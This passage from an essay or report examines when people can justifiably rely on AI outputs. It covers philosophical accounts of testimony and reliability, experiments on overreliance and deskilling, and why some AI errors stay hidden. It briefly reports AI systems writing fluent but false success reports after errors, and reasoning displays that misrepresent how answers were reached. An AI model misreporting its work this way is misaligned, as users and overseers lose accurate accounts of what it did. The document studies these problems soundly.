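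Goldman suggests that track records may be the best evidence of all. A novice with no opinions of his own in the field can sometimes judge one, because a claim that only experts can assess today may become one that anybody can assess later. In 2000, only an astronomer could say whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there that day will be able to see whether it happens. Similarly, a car owner who could not have diagnosed a fault can tell that the mechanic's repair worked. Someone who keeps getting such questions right, when each has countless possible answers, is not just lucky.

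AI systems are easier to examine in this way than people, because a tester can put thousands of questions with known answers to one system in an afternoon. But the method works only where someone finds out whether the answer was right. A radiation dose that is a tenth too high, unlike a wrong eclipse prediction, may go unnoticed. A user's own impression of how often an AI system has been right is therefore a poor substitute for a record measured by testers.

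Laypeople can learn something from all five tests, but with AI systems they learn most from people who have tested the system or worked independently of it. Talking to the system helps much less, unless it leads the user to something he can check.

### Testimony, instrument or authority

Goldman's tests are for experts who make assertions, and it is disputed whether AI systems make any. Karnatak and colleagues call AI outputs "testimony-like" and apply the theory of testimony to them without claiming that the systems believe or know anything. They assume that a system must be accurate and add three other requirements. It should make its limits visible when the user is deciding whether to rely on it, let the user inspect and contest the basis of an output, and treat users and the people affected as having knowledge worth hearing. A list of citations meets the second requirement only if the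 user can tell whether each source supports the claim it is cited for.

*The Inconsistency Critique* (2026) takes up the philosopher Edward Craig's distinction between an informant and a mere source of information. A thermometer is a mere source, so people check whether it is calibrated, not whether it is honest. They challenge informants, accept their retractions and get annoyed when they are evasive. *The Inconsistency Critique* argues that people's dealings with AI systems implicitly commit them to treating the outputs as a kind of testimony. People do argue with chatbots, but they also argue with satellite navigation, and how they treat a system only partly settles what it can do for them.

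In particular, it doesn't provide anyone who is responsible for the output. According to *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026), a language model inherits "artifacts of testimonial practice, not testimonial standing". The model learned from texts in which people took responsibility for what they told each other, but no speaker takes responsibility for the sentences it produces. If so, Omar can rely on the model, but there is no one in the exchange for him to trust.

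*Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives a different reason to hesitate before calling the output testimony. It argues that a language model continues a text by following learned patterns of what tends to come next, and that this is not judgement, even when a reader can't tell the result from a judgement. That is a reason to treat the output as an instrument reading. In reply, *Beyond Epistemia* (2026) rejects the stage-by-stage comparison between minds and models, and argues that an output's standing depends on how people and institutions interpret and use it.

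The instrument account's advice to ask for the calibration is sound, but it is harder to follow with a language model than with a thermometer. A thermometer measures one quantity over a stated range, whereas a language model will produce a sentence about anything, and the sentence looks the same whether or not anyone has tested the model on that subject.

Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, takes the third position. He argues that some AI systems are epistemic authorities, meaning roughly that they are much better placed than their users to reach the truth in some field and can help them reach it. If so, a user might do best to adopt the authority's view and set his own reasons aside, which philosophers call preemption. The argument for preemption is about track records. Suppose an AI system answers 950 out of 1,000 yes-or-no questions correctly, Omar answers 700 correctly, and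 his mistakes are independent of the system's. They will disagree on 320 questions, and the system will be right on 285 of these. Omar gets 950 right if he always follows the system, but only about 825 if he tosses a coin whenever they disagree.

Lange nevertheless rejects preemption for AI. A user impressed by a system's record may assume that its output already accounts for his own reasons, and the output contains no sign of doubt that might warn him. If the system gives a verdict without reasons, a doctor who drops her own reasons in favor of it has nothing left with which to judge the next case. Lange proposes that users treat the output as one weighty reason among others and defer to it by default, except in four situations: when the question lies outside the field in which testers have validated the system, when there is evidence of bias or repeated errors, when a comparably reliable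 authority disagrees, and when the user has independent reasons that the output plausibly does not reflect.

In practice this is preemption with exceptions, which may be fine. In the example, suppose Omar overrides the system only on 40 questions where he knows something it was not told, and is right on 30 of them. His score rises from 950 to 970. But he has to recognise such cases. He knows that he has not had surgery, and the system that wrote his summary lacked this information, but he has no idea that it is relevant. He could give an AI system a full account of his situation and ask again, or let his doctor decide what matters in it. Lange concludes that few current AI systems meet his requirements, though some narrow medical imaging systems come close.

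Whichever account is right, a user needs to know how often the system is correct on questions like theirs. Testimony requires a competent speaker, an instrument must be calibrated, and an authority must do better than its users.

### Justified by reliability alone

Some philosophers think a good enough answer to that question is all the justification anyone needs. Durán and Formanek call their version of this view computational reliabilism, and developed it for computer simulations in *Grounds for trust* (2019). A simulation may have more steps than any human could survey. If researchers had to survey every step, they could never be justified in believing the result.

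They avoid this by adapting the process reliabilism of Goldman, who also proposed the five tests. On that theory, a belief is justified if it results from a reliable process, meaning one that tends to produce true beliefs. Goldman compares such a process to a good espresso machine. If a good cup comes from a reliable machine, and not by luck from a bad one, the next cup is likely to be good too. In the same way, a researcher is justified in believing the result of a reliable simulation even if she cannot follow the computation.

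She can't establish reliability by following the steps, so she needs another source of evidence. *Grounds for trust* lists four: verification and validation, tests of whether results are robust, a history of successful and unsuccessful uses, and expert knowledge. Verification means checking whether the program correctly represents the mathematical model behind it, and validation means checking whether the model fits the world well enough for its intended use. Helen's dose program had passed validation at a single depth, but nobody had verified the coefficient in its code. Durán and Formanek consider expert knowledge a rather weak source by itself because it can be idiosyncratic.

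*Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) extends the theory to machine learning and sorts the signs of reliability into three groups: the algorithm's technical performance, the scientific practice around it, and the social processes by which communities accept it. A microscope's reputation has a similar basis in the laws of optics, the user's knowledge, and a community that can reject an observation.

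Durán insists that a high score is not enough to justify believing a program's output. In 2016, the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a program on more than 1,850 identity photographs to sort faces into criminal and non-criminal. It scored 0.954 on a standard measure, which Durán takes to mean it was right about 95 per cent of the time. When they assigned the labels at random and trained it again, accuracy fell to 48 per cent, so the program had evidently found some real difference between the two sets of pictures. Durán denies that this justifies believing that someone is a criminal because of their face. No body of knowledge connects faces to criminality, and the developers could not establish a connection by pointing to the same functions that had produced the output.

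A program that was right 95 per cent of the time can still fail to count as reliable by Durán's own definition, partly because of what the definition measures. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) describes computational reliabilism as frequentist, which would make reliability a matter of how often the algorithm is right. Durán prefers to call it a propensity, meaning that the algorithm would usually be right over an appropriate range of cases if they came up. A program could do well on one collection of photographs because of some difference in how people took or selected them, and fail on the next. Durán himself wonders whether the accuracy would hold up with larger and more varied data. Background knowledge helps people judge how far a record of accuracy applies beyond the cases that produced it.

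### Knowing that something works without knowing why

Hila (2024), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, accepts that reliable processes pass knowledge on but denies that they produce it. For Hila, producing knowledge requires reflective justification, meaning access to the reasons why a claim is true. Commuters who cross a bridge, for example, rely on engineering standards they have never seen. A structural engineer may also have learned those standards as mere rules, but she can examine the reasons behind them and propose changes when new evidence comes in. In Hila's view, language models reliably transmit information that people have already justified, but they lack access to the reasons and reproduce any errors in their training data.

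The commuters are entitled to cross the bridge because somebody else still understands why it is safe. Hila holds that everyone has a duty to apply the highest standards of reasoning within their own field and to keep evaluating the sources they depend on outside it. If the engineers also began to accept reliable outputs that they didn't understand, the bridges might stand for years, but fewer people would be able to tell when a standard no longer suited the materials or the traffic. Hila is therefore mainly concerned with experts and institutions.

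However, AI systems can do more than transmit what people have already worked out. Monperrus's coding agent found out how a messaging application structures its replies by sending a request and looking at the result. Hila accepts that AI systems can detect new patterns, but holds that these count as knowledge only once people can explain them. One may use the word that way, but people reasonably used many of the tools and habits Hayek had in mind long before anyone could explain why they worked.

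### Where the chain ends if nobody has the evidence

In Omar's case, Hardwig's chain ends, as it should, with people who have the evidence. The AI system that wrote the summary is a link in the middle and may have dropped something, but the researchers treated the patients and have the data, and his doctor can read what they published. The coding agent's discovery is different, because the agent ran the experiment and perhaps no person has read the result. In the physics collaboration, nobody had all the evidence, but for the most part somebody had each piece of it, whereas in the agent's case there is a piece that no person has. Taken literally, Hardwig's condition implies that people who rely on the program are relying on nothing.

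Even if the agent has the evidence because it examined the reply, B still needs good reasons to believe that the agent's reasons are good. The most obvious place to look is how often such agents turn out to be right.

A measured record of reliability can end the chain with or without that assumption. Suppose testers compare 300 randomly chosen outputs of a system with the correct answers and find no errors. If one output in 100 were wrong, this would happen only about 5 per cent of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049), so they have decent evidence that the error rate is below 1 per cent. They may be unable to explain any of the outputs, but they have evidence about the process that produced them. If Almassi and Moretti are right, that is also evidence for the next output. The chain ends with people who have checked the system's answers against the world. A nurse's confidence in a thermometer also rests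 on such checks, whether or not she knows how it works.

This changes Hardwig's condition somewhat. He wanted someone to have the evidence for *p*, but now someone has evidence that the source of *p* is usually right. This seems acceptable for most purposes, although it gives up the explanation that Hila cares about.

The record also needs support. *Grounds for trust* gives the example of a simulation that depends on a random number generator. If the generator's numbers are not random, the simulation's results are worthless, however good the rest of it is. Durán and Formanek therefore require the sources of reliability to be reliable themselves, and admit in a footnote that they cannot say where this series ends. In practice, it can end where testers observe the correct answers themselves or obtain them by a method they understand. If the "correct" answers came from another AI system, that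 system's reliability needs support too.

The record covers only the kind of case the testers tried. If they repeated the measurement at 10 cm 300 times, Helen's dose program would pass every time, even with the wrong coefficient in it. To get equally good evidence that fewer than one output in 1,000 is wrong, they would need about 3,000 error-free results, and they would have to start again if the developer changed the system in a way that might affect its outputs.

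### Relying without believing

These arguments mostly concern whether someone is justified in believing a claim. Whether they should act on it is a separate question, even if they have read it. Suppose Omar believes anything that is at least 95 per cent likely, and the summary's advice is 98 per cent likely to be right for him. He is justified in believing it by his own standard. But whether he should act on it also depends on how much an error would harm him, as it does with any output he can't check. His evidence is the same however large that harm would be.

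It can also be reasonable to act on a theory's predictions without believing the theory. Ptolemy's model of the heavens made accurate predictions but was wrong about how the planets move, and Durán mentions it as a warning against inferring truth from predictive success. But someone who only wanted to know where a planet would appear next month could sensibly have used Ptolemy's tables. A beneficiary is often in that position, since she needs a good result from the knowledge.

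Helen has no belief about the study to justify, but one can still ask whether the arrangement that produced her dose deserves her reliance. *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results* counts the public among those with a stake in a computational system, and holds that responsible agents cannot just assume that its results are correct, because an error could have serious moral and legal consequences. Helen can hardly assess software she has never heard of, so somebody has to do it for her. Likewise, Karnatak and colleagues require that users be able to inspect and contest an output, which makes sense here only if the requirement applies to the hospital's staff.

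A person or an institution that takes up a model's output can also serve as the missing speaker. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* points out that measurement, review and correction may then become possible. A hospital that adopts the planning software can have a physicist measure the dose at several depths and repeat the measurements after each update. It can give someone the authority to stop a treatment that looks wrong, and it can answer for the result, whatever liability law requires of it.

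Two hospitals might give Helen the same dose and the same leaflet, but in the first a physicist has measured the beam at 10 and 20 cm, while in the second everyone assumes that the supplier did. Her reliance is better founded in the first hospital, although nothing in her own mind is different. She could ask whether anyone has measured the beam, and by whom and when, without understanding the physics.

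## How well do people catch AI errors, and does the skill last?

The physicist who measures Helen's beam can check the software's figure against an instrument, but a person reading an AI system's answer often has only their own knowledge to check it against. Researchers test how well people do this by giving them AI answers, some of them wrong, and observing how they respond to the wrong ones. Overreliance means accepting a wrong output that one could have rejected. In one experiment, people followed four out of five wrong answers, while in another, wrong advice did harm in fewer than one assessment in a hundred. Much of the difference comes from who took part and what the researchers counted.

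### Puzzles and film trivia

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave people seven questions from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which the first answer that comes to mind is usually wrong. In the best-known such question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.

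In the first of three experiments, 359 people answered the questions in a university laboratory. 121 worked alone, and 238 could open a chat with ChatGPT beside each question. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, at random, with a short rationale each time.

People with access to a chatbot opened it on slightly more than half of the questions. When they did, they followed 92.7 per cent of its right answers and 79.8 per cent of its wrong ones. People working alone got 45.8 per cent of the questions right. Those with access to the chatbot got 71.0 per cent right where its answer was right and 31.5 per cent where it was wrong, including on questions where they never opened it. They were also more confident, at 77 out of 100 compared with 65, and their confidence did not fall significantly when more of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

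Shaw and Nave define cognitive surrender as adopting an AI system's answer with little scrutiny. They contrast it with offloading, where someone hands over part of a task, such as the arithmetic, but keeps thinking about the problem.

The 80 per cent figure makes the damage look larger than it was, because some of these people would have answered "ten cents" anyway. If the chatbot affects only those who open the chat, the whole fall from 45.8 to 31.5 per cent comes from the 53 per cent of questions on which people opened it. That means about 27 of every 100 wrong answers that people looked at cost them a right one. The average score of people with access, about 51 per cent, was even a little higher than that of people without it. If *q* is the share of questions on which the chatbot is right, and people treat its answers the same way whatever *q* is, they break even when

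$$71.0\,q + 31.5\,(1-q) = 45.8$$

which gives *q* ≈ 0.36. This threshold is low because the chatbot's mistakes were the ones people tend to make themselves. A wrong answer to a question that most people get right would do more harm.

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, ran five experiments with 3,132 people. They asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and participants could always decline to answer. They chose details that people rarely write about online, and the language model they used got nearly all the questions wrong.

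In the second experiment, anyone who asked the AI for advice saw wrong answers that the researchers had prepared. People with access to this advice declined to answer 3 per cent of the questions, compared with 44 per cent for people without it. The third experiment, with 812 people, also measured accuracy and confidence. Without AI, people answered 28 per cent of the questions correctly and their average confidence was about 30 out of 100, while with AI they answered 10 per cent correctly and their confidence was 76. In the last experiment, the advice appeared automatically, like an AI summary above search results, and people declined to answer 1 per cent of the questions, compared with 35 per cent without the advice.

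The participants' behavior is understandable, since an AI system usually knows more about films than they do. Three stronger models that the researchers tried often got most of the questions right. So the experiments show how people behave when a generally good source is weak in one area, but not how often they will encounter such a weakness.

### Doctors in their own field

Doctors answering questions in their own field deferred to the AI less often. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, asked 46 physicians in dermatology to answer 16 multiple-choice questions each. After each question, the physicians saw an answer from an AI system called CORA and could change their own. CORA searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and cites what it finds. Its wrong answers were its own mistakes, not errors planted by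 the researchers.

The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. They corrected 110 wrong answers and gave up 23 right ones, 17 of them after wrong advice from CORA. CORA was wrong in 48 cases where the physician had been right, so the physicians gave up the right answer in 35 per cent of those cases.

Other researchers report much lower figures. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists judged whether tumour cells made up more or less than 25 per cent of a tissue sample. They dropped a correct judgement after wrong AI advice in 38 of 560 assessments (about 7 per cent) and corrected a wrong one after good advice in 29. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which pathologists became less accurate with AI in 32 of 5,264 assessments (0.6 per cent) and more accurate in 477.

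But these percentages are shares of all assessments, including the many in which the AI was right. If an AI system is wrong in one case in a hundred, it can mislead doctors in at most 1 per cent of cases, even if they follow it blindly. By contrast, the 35 per cent in the dermatology experiment is a share of only the cases in which a physician had a correct diagnosis to defend. The low figures show that the two pathology systems seldom misled anyone, which is what matters to patients, but they are weak evidence of how well pathologists would notice if a system got worse.

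*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in ordinary practice, in which some patients used a chatbot before seeing a specialist. The researchers could not tell from the physicians' notes which patients had used it, and concluded that the physicians had not simply copied its content. This is reassuring, but a physician who adopted a sound suggestion might well write the same note as one who had thought of it alone.

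### Why wrong answers get through

Fluent wording may be one reason. Karnatak and colleagues noted that people take it as a sign of credibility, and the confidence of the people in the film experiments fits this. But there is little direct evidence that fluent wording makes people accept more wrong answers. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, calls the idea plausible but says the studies it found had not tested it. Researchers could test it by giving people the same wrong answer in fluent and in clumsy wording.

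Many AI systems also display reasoning before they answer. The model generates a series of steps, called a chain of thought, and bases its answer partly on them, which tends to make the answer more accurate. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) argues that the display encourages people to mistake the form of reasoning for understanding. The steps read like a careful person's thoughts, but they do not always reflect how the model reached its answer. The user may see only a summary by a smaller model, or just a label such as "analysing".

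Lack and colleagues argue that the display makes people think of the system as a reasoner, and that people defer to it if they also believe it reasons better than they do. They report no experiment of their own. Their advice to discourage people from asking models for reasons seems too strong, since a step that a reader can check against a source is useful even if it played no part in producing the answer.

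Attention tends to fall after a long run of correct outputs. Parasuraman and Manzey, who reviewed research on automated systems in aviation, medicine and the military in 2010, attributed overreliance to how people divide their attention, according to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026). In a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI system. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3 per cent of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5 per cent when it was wrong. All the radiologists saw the 10 correct suggestions first, so nobody can tell how much of the difference that run caused.

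Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, use "calibration debt" to mean the gap between how much people rely on a system and how much they have reason to. They suggest that this gap grows with repeated satisfactory use, because severe failures are too rare to correct it. They give no data, but arithmetic supports part of the idea. A system that errs once in 200 outputs has a 61 per cent chance of producing 100 correct outputs in a row, and one that errs once in 2,000 has a 95 per cent chance. A user who has seen 100 correct answers therefore has little idea which system they are using.

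Time pressure does not seem to make people much worse at catching AI errors. In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, a limit of 30 seconds per question made people less accurate overall, but there was no reliable sign that it made them worse at telling the chatbot's right answers from its wrong ones. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, pathologists gave in to wrong advice about as often under time pressure as without it, but when they gave in under time pressure, their estimates were further from the truth.

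More time or attention does not help someone who, like Omar, lacks the knowledge to see the error. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated diagnostic study of 223 healthcare professionals in which wrong AI advice pushed accuracy well below what they achieved without AI. The same review reports that junior doctors and non-specialists agree with wrong outputs more often than others. According to *What's the Difference?* (2026), wrong advice from a language model can affect even physicians with training in AI.

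In the mammogram experiment, inexperienced radiologists did almost as well as very experienced ones when the AI's suggestions were correct, getting 79.7 per cent of cases right. When the suggestions were wrong, the inexperienced radiologists got only 19.8 per cent right. A hospital that had looked only at cases where the AI was right would have thought the two groups about equally good.

### What has helped, and what it costs

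Shaw and Nave's third experiment tested money and feedback together on 450 people online. One group got 20 cents and a chance in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned after every question whether they had been right. The table gives the percentage of questions people answered correctly. The no-AI figures are less precise because each person answered only one question without access to the chatbot.

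| Group | No AI | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No payment or feedback | 42.4 | 68.5 | 30.7 |
| Payment and feedback | 64.2 | 81.0 | 45.5 |

People with payment and feedback rejected 42.3 per cent of the wrong answers they looked at, compared with 20.0 per cent in the other group. But they also did much better than the other group when working without AI, so they may have thought harder about everything. They still did worse when the chatbot was wrong than when they had no chatbot. Such feedback also requires somebody who already knows the right answer, in which case there is often little need to ask an AI.

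Financial incentives alone had a smaller effect. Marcoccia and colleagues gave some people ten cents for each right answer and took away ten cents for each wrong one. In the experiment with 812 people, this raised accuracy with AI from 10 to 17 per cent, still well below the 28 per cent that people achieved with neither AI nor payment. People with money at stake asked for advice slightly less often, 4.9 times in six questions compared with 5.4.

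Another remedy is to make people commit to an answer before they see the AI's. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) reports that earlier research found this reduces overreliance. In the best-known experiment, by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos in 2021, people also gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. The dermatologists all committed first and still deferred to the AI in 17 of 48 cases, but no comparison group saw the AI's answer first, so we can't tell whether committing first helped.

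*AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a randomised trial from the same year in which doctors used AI for either a first or a second opinion. Both arrangements led to better diagnoses than conventional resources, but doctors working with the AI did not automatically do better than the AI alone. The paper also cites an earlier trial in which doctors with GPT-4 scored higher on patient-care tasks but took longer over them.

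To commit first, the person has to find an answer, which is often the work they wanted to avoid. Omar can't do this because he has no answer to give. Committing first can also backfire when the AI makes the same mistake as the person. *What's the Difference?* cites research in which pathologists became more attached to their own wrong estimates because the AI's estimates were wrong in the same way.

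Showing uncertainty can help too. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, an experiment from 2024, people answered medical questions with the help of an AI search engine. When its answers included phrases like the one in the title, people agreed with it less often and got more questions right. This works only if the system tends to mark wrong outputs as uncertain. Suppose 50 of 1,000 outputs are wrong, and the system marks 100 as uncertain, including 30 of the wrong ones. A user who checks only the marked outputs does a tenth of the work and can find up to 30 errors. The other 20 are among the 900 unmarked outputs, and the user is unlikely to catch them if they assume unmarked outputs are correct. The model that left surgery out of Omar's summary may not have marked any sentence in it as uncertain.

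Showing sources had the largest measured effect on the dermatologists, both helping and misleading them. They rated whether each source that CORA cited supported its answer. When they had been wrong and CORA was right, they switched to the right answer 77 per cent of the time if at least one source seemed to support it, and 34 per cent if none did. When they had been right and CORA was wrong, they kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases if no source seemed to support CORA's answer, but in only 8 of 23 if at least one did.

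Chanda and colleagues did not assign supporting sources at random, so this is an association. Cases with a convincing source might also have been harder, or physicians might have rated a source more favourably once the answer had persuaded them. On balance, the sources were still a useful signal, since CORA was right on 93 per cent of the questions where most raters saw support and on 66 per cent of the rest. Omar's summary would pass this test, because the study supports every sentence in it.

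*Trusting the Tool* reports that explanations of an AI's answer can increase overreliance, but that they reduce it when checking the answer is easy compared with solving the problem alone. This may be the most useful finding for designers, because it suggests that a remedy should make checking easier, not just add text to read. Similarly, in an experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), 2,784 participants labelled data with AI suggestions and corrected fewer of the wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort.

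### When the AI checks the expert

AI systems can also check people's work. In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) had 157 people play a student planning courses with a human adviser. In half of the versions, the student picked an invalid course and the adviser missed the mistake at first. An AI assistant then flagged it, either automatically or when the adviser consulted it, or the adviser found it in a rule book without any AI. Every student ended up with a valid schedule, and none could check it independently.

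The students trusted an adviser less when the adviser had made a mistake, even though the mistake did them no harm. Their average trust rating fell from 85 to 64 out of 100 when the adviser worked without AI, and from 83 to 67 when the adviser consulted the AI assistant. They trusted the AI assistant no more when it caught a mistake than when there was none to catch. The drop in trust in the adviser seemed smallest when the AI stepped in automatically, but the differences between the three arrangements were not statistically significant, and the experiment was too small to rule out modest differences.

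The assistant in this experiment was never wrong, so the results don't show how people would react to a false alarm. But they suggest a problem for any institution that adds such a checker. Clients trust an adviser less when they see a mistake, even a harmless one that has already been corrected, but mistakes they don't notice don't reduce their trust. Advisers therefore have some reason to prefer a checker whose work clients don't see, or no checker at all.

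### Whether the skill lasts

These experiments measure how well people catch errors today. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), an article about industrial plants and aircraft, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why they might get worse at it. Designers automate a process because they think the human operator is unreliable, then leave the same operator to watch the machine and take over when it fails. But operators keep their skill by using it. Those who have only watched for a long time may be inexperienced again when they have to step in, probably because something unusual has happened. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automatic systems, which rarely need anyone to intervene, may require the greatest investment in training.

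If she is right, a person who checks AI outputs instead of doing the work will slowly get worse at checking, and will then have less to gain from it.

The best-known evidence comes from *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, which Budzyń and colleagues published in The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology in 2025. They studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI system to help doctors spot polyps, and compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4 per cent) before the AI was introduced and in 145 of 648 (22.4 per cent) afterwards. The fall was 6 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

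Shaw and Nave cite this as evidence that repeatedly deferring to AI can erode unaided performance. The result is consistent with that, but the study is observational, and something else may have changed at the same time. In the second period the doctors also did 734 examinations with AI and found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of them, a lower rate than they had achieved without AI three months earlier, although trials generally find that such systems raise detection. Total examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been more hurried, or the additional patients may have had fewer adenomas to find. Three months is also a short time in which to lose a skill built over thousands of examinations.

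People who are still learning may fail to acquire this skill in the first place. Shen and Tamkin, of the AI company Anthropic, tested this in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026). They asked 52 programmers, most of them junior, to complete tasks with an unfamiliar Python library, and let a randomly chosen half use an AI assistant. In a quiz straight afterwards, the AI group averaged 50 per cent and the others 67 per cent. The gap was largest on questions about debugging, the skill one would most want in someone checking AI-written code. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance.

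Some programmers in the AI group asked the assistant for explanations or asked it conceptual questions, and they scored about as well as those without AI. Those who let it write most of the code did worst. The programmers chose how to use it, so the more curious or capable ones may have asked better questions. The experiment also involved only 52 people, one session and an immediate quiz, so it can't show whether the gap would last or whether practice at work would close it.

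*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) tested a larger group on a simpler task. In its second experiment, 349 people solved fraction problems with an AI assistant and 318 solved them without one, and then everyone did three more problems alone. The people who had used AI did worse on those three problems and gave up more readily. The researchers had tested everyone on easy fractions beforehand, and they removed a sidebar from both groups before the last problems, so differences in ability and the surprise of losing a tool are poor explanations for the result. This study, too, covered only a single session.

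Learners may not notice that they are learning less. *Trusting the Tool* mentions research on office-type work, where people with fluent AI help felt they understood a great deal but learned the least.

Bainbridge suggested letting operators take manual control briefly during each shift or, where that is impossible, practise on a simulator. For endoscopists, this would mean switching the AI off for some examinations and accepting that they might miss some adenomas it would have found. But the Polish doctors still did almost half of their examinations without AI after it was introduced, and their detection rate fell in those examinations. Either that much practice is not enough to maintain the skill, or the fall had another cause.

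## When does an error stay hidden until it does harm?

An error that nobody catches when an AI system delivers its output can still show up when somebody uses that output. A traveller with the wrong train time finds out on the platform, but Helen, who is getting about a tenth more radiation than her doctor prescribed, may never find out. Economists have a classification for this difference, though they developed it for things people buy.

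### Quality that shows before purchase, after use or never

In 1970 the economist Phillip Nelson distinguished search goods, whose quality buyers can judge by inspection before purchase, from experience goods, whose quality they discover only by buying or using them. Dulleck and Kerschbamer's *The Economics of Credence Goods* gives clothes as an example of a search good and wine as an example of an experience good. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added credence goods, whose quality the buyer can't judge even afterwards. Their typical example was repairs.

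Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, trace the difficulty to customers not knowing what they need. If a car needs only a motor adjustment, a mechanic who replaces the whole engine will also get it running. The customer sees that the car works, but not that a much smaller repair would have been enough. A bad result also proves little. *Credence Goods and Fraudulent Experts* points out that a wisdom tooth may hurt even though it was in perfect condition at the last check-up, so a toothache doesn't show that the dentist missed something.

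Economists have mostly studied credence goods because sellers can exploit the buyer's ignorance. Dulleck and Kerschbamer cite a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to undergo one of seven major operations than doctors and their families were, though part of the gap may be because doctors' families are healthier. Two remedies are to let customers verify which treatment they received and to make sellers liable if it was inadequate. Both work by changing the seller's incentives, so they may lead an AI developer to test more carefully. But an AI system can be wrong without anyone having a motive to deceive, and then there may be nothing about the seller to arouse suspicion.

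Customers who see a bad incentive can stay away. In one of the simulated markets in *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025), language models played both customers and experts, and customers could verify which treatment they received. No customer approached an expert, partly because most experts set prices that gave them a reason to provide the cheap treatment whatever the problem was. Customers have no similar sign to warn them of a silent error.

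AI outputs fall into all three classes. Someone who asks for a limerick can read it and decide whether it is funny. A program that crashes is an experience good, because the user soon discovers the fault by running it. If the program runs but calculates a pension wrongly, running it doesn't reveal the error. A traveller discovers most of the mistakes in a travel plan during the trip, such as a closed museum or an impossible connection, but may never learn that there was a faster train.

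A diagnosis is often a credence good, because some patients recover despite the wrong treatment and others get worse despite the right one. A legal opinion that no court tests is also a credence good. If an AI system tells a couple that their home-made will is valid, they may be satisfied with the answer for thirty years. A judge will first look at the will after both of them have died, and may never examine it closely if no relative contests it.

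The class also depends on the user's expertise. Dulleck and Kerschbamer note that a patient with a medical education might be able to tell whether a treatment is necessary. A physicist can read the coefficient in Helen's dose program and look it up, so for the physicist the program is close to a search good.

People who use an output may also think they have judged its accuracy when they have judged something else, such as how convenient it was to get. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) cites an experiment in which people found searching with a language model more satisfying even when it led them to less accurate decisions.

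### What keeps an error hidden

Seven conditions make it more likely that an error will go unnoticed until it does harm. Any one may be enough, but several often occur together.

Most obviously, an error stays hidden when the output looks normal. Suppose an AI system translates a lease and turns two months' notice into three. The tenant would question sixty months, but three is as ordinary as two. *FailureAtlas* (2026), a catalogue of failures in the infrastructure that runs language models, similarly distinguishes loud failures from silent ones. Loud failures, such as crashes, set off standard monitoring. In silent failures, the system reports success even though, for example, part of a conversation has disappeared or a cheaper model has replaced the one the user asked for. Operators notice and fix the loud failures, so the silent ones remain. Products go through a similar selection, since,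 as Kasneci and Kasneci observe, organisations rarely adopt a system that looks obviously broken.

Language models can also make an error look normal after it has occurred. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) uses "fail-plausible" for cases in which a model receives an error message in its input and writes a fluent but false report based on it.

The frequency of silent errors is hard to estimate because the ones nobody notices are missing from the records. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) classed 19 of 36 public incidents as silent, but all 36 were eventually noticed.

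An error also lasts longer when there is no independent check. A museum uses an AI system to translate an old letter from a language that nobody on its staff reads, and prints the translation on a label. Bajaj would call the museum's blindness to errors incidental, because it could hire a translator to check the text but has not done so. Blindness is structural if nothing the organisation can observe would distinguish a failing system from a working one. The blindness in the case of Helen's dose program is also incidental, since a measurement at a second depth would expose the wrong coefficient.

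The philosopher Eric Schliesser expects AI answers to become harder to check (*In the Next Great Transformation AI will not eliminate genuine expertise*, 2026). An AI system may answer a research problem correctly without giving steps that a person could follow, and then only somebody very skilled can check the answer. He argues that as AI systems take over the easier problems, people will understand less of the surrounding field, which will make checking harder still. He offers no data for this prediction, but it fits the concern that people lose skills they don't use.

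Sometimes an error stays hidden because the harm comes late. On the advice of an AI system, a homeowner insulates an old wall with a material that traps damp. The house is warmer that winter, but the beams rot eight years later. In the meantime he has recommended the system to his neighbours and followed its advice on the roof. The insulation is an experience good in the end, but for eight years he can judge it no better than if it were a credence good.

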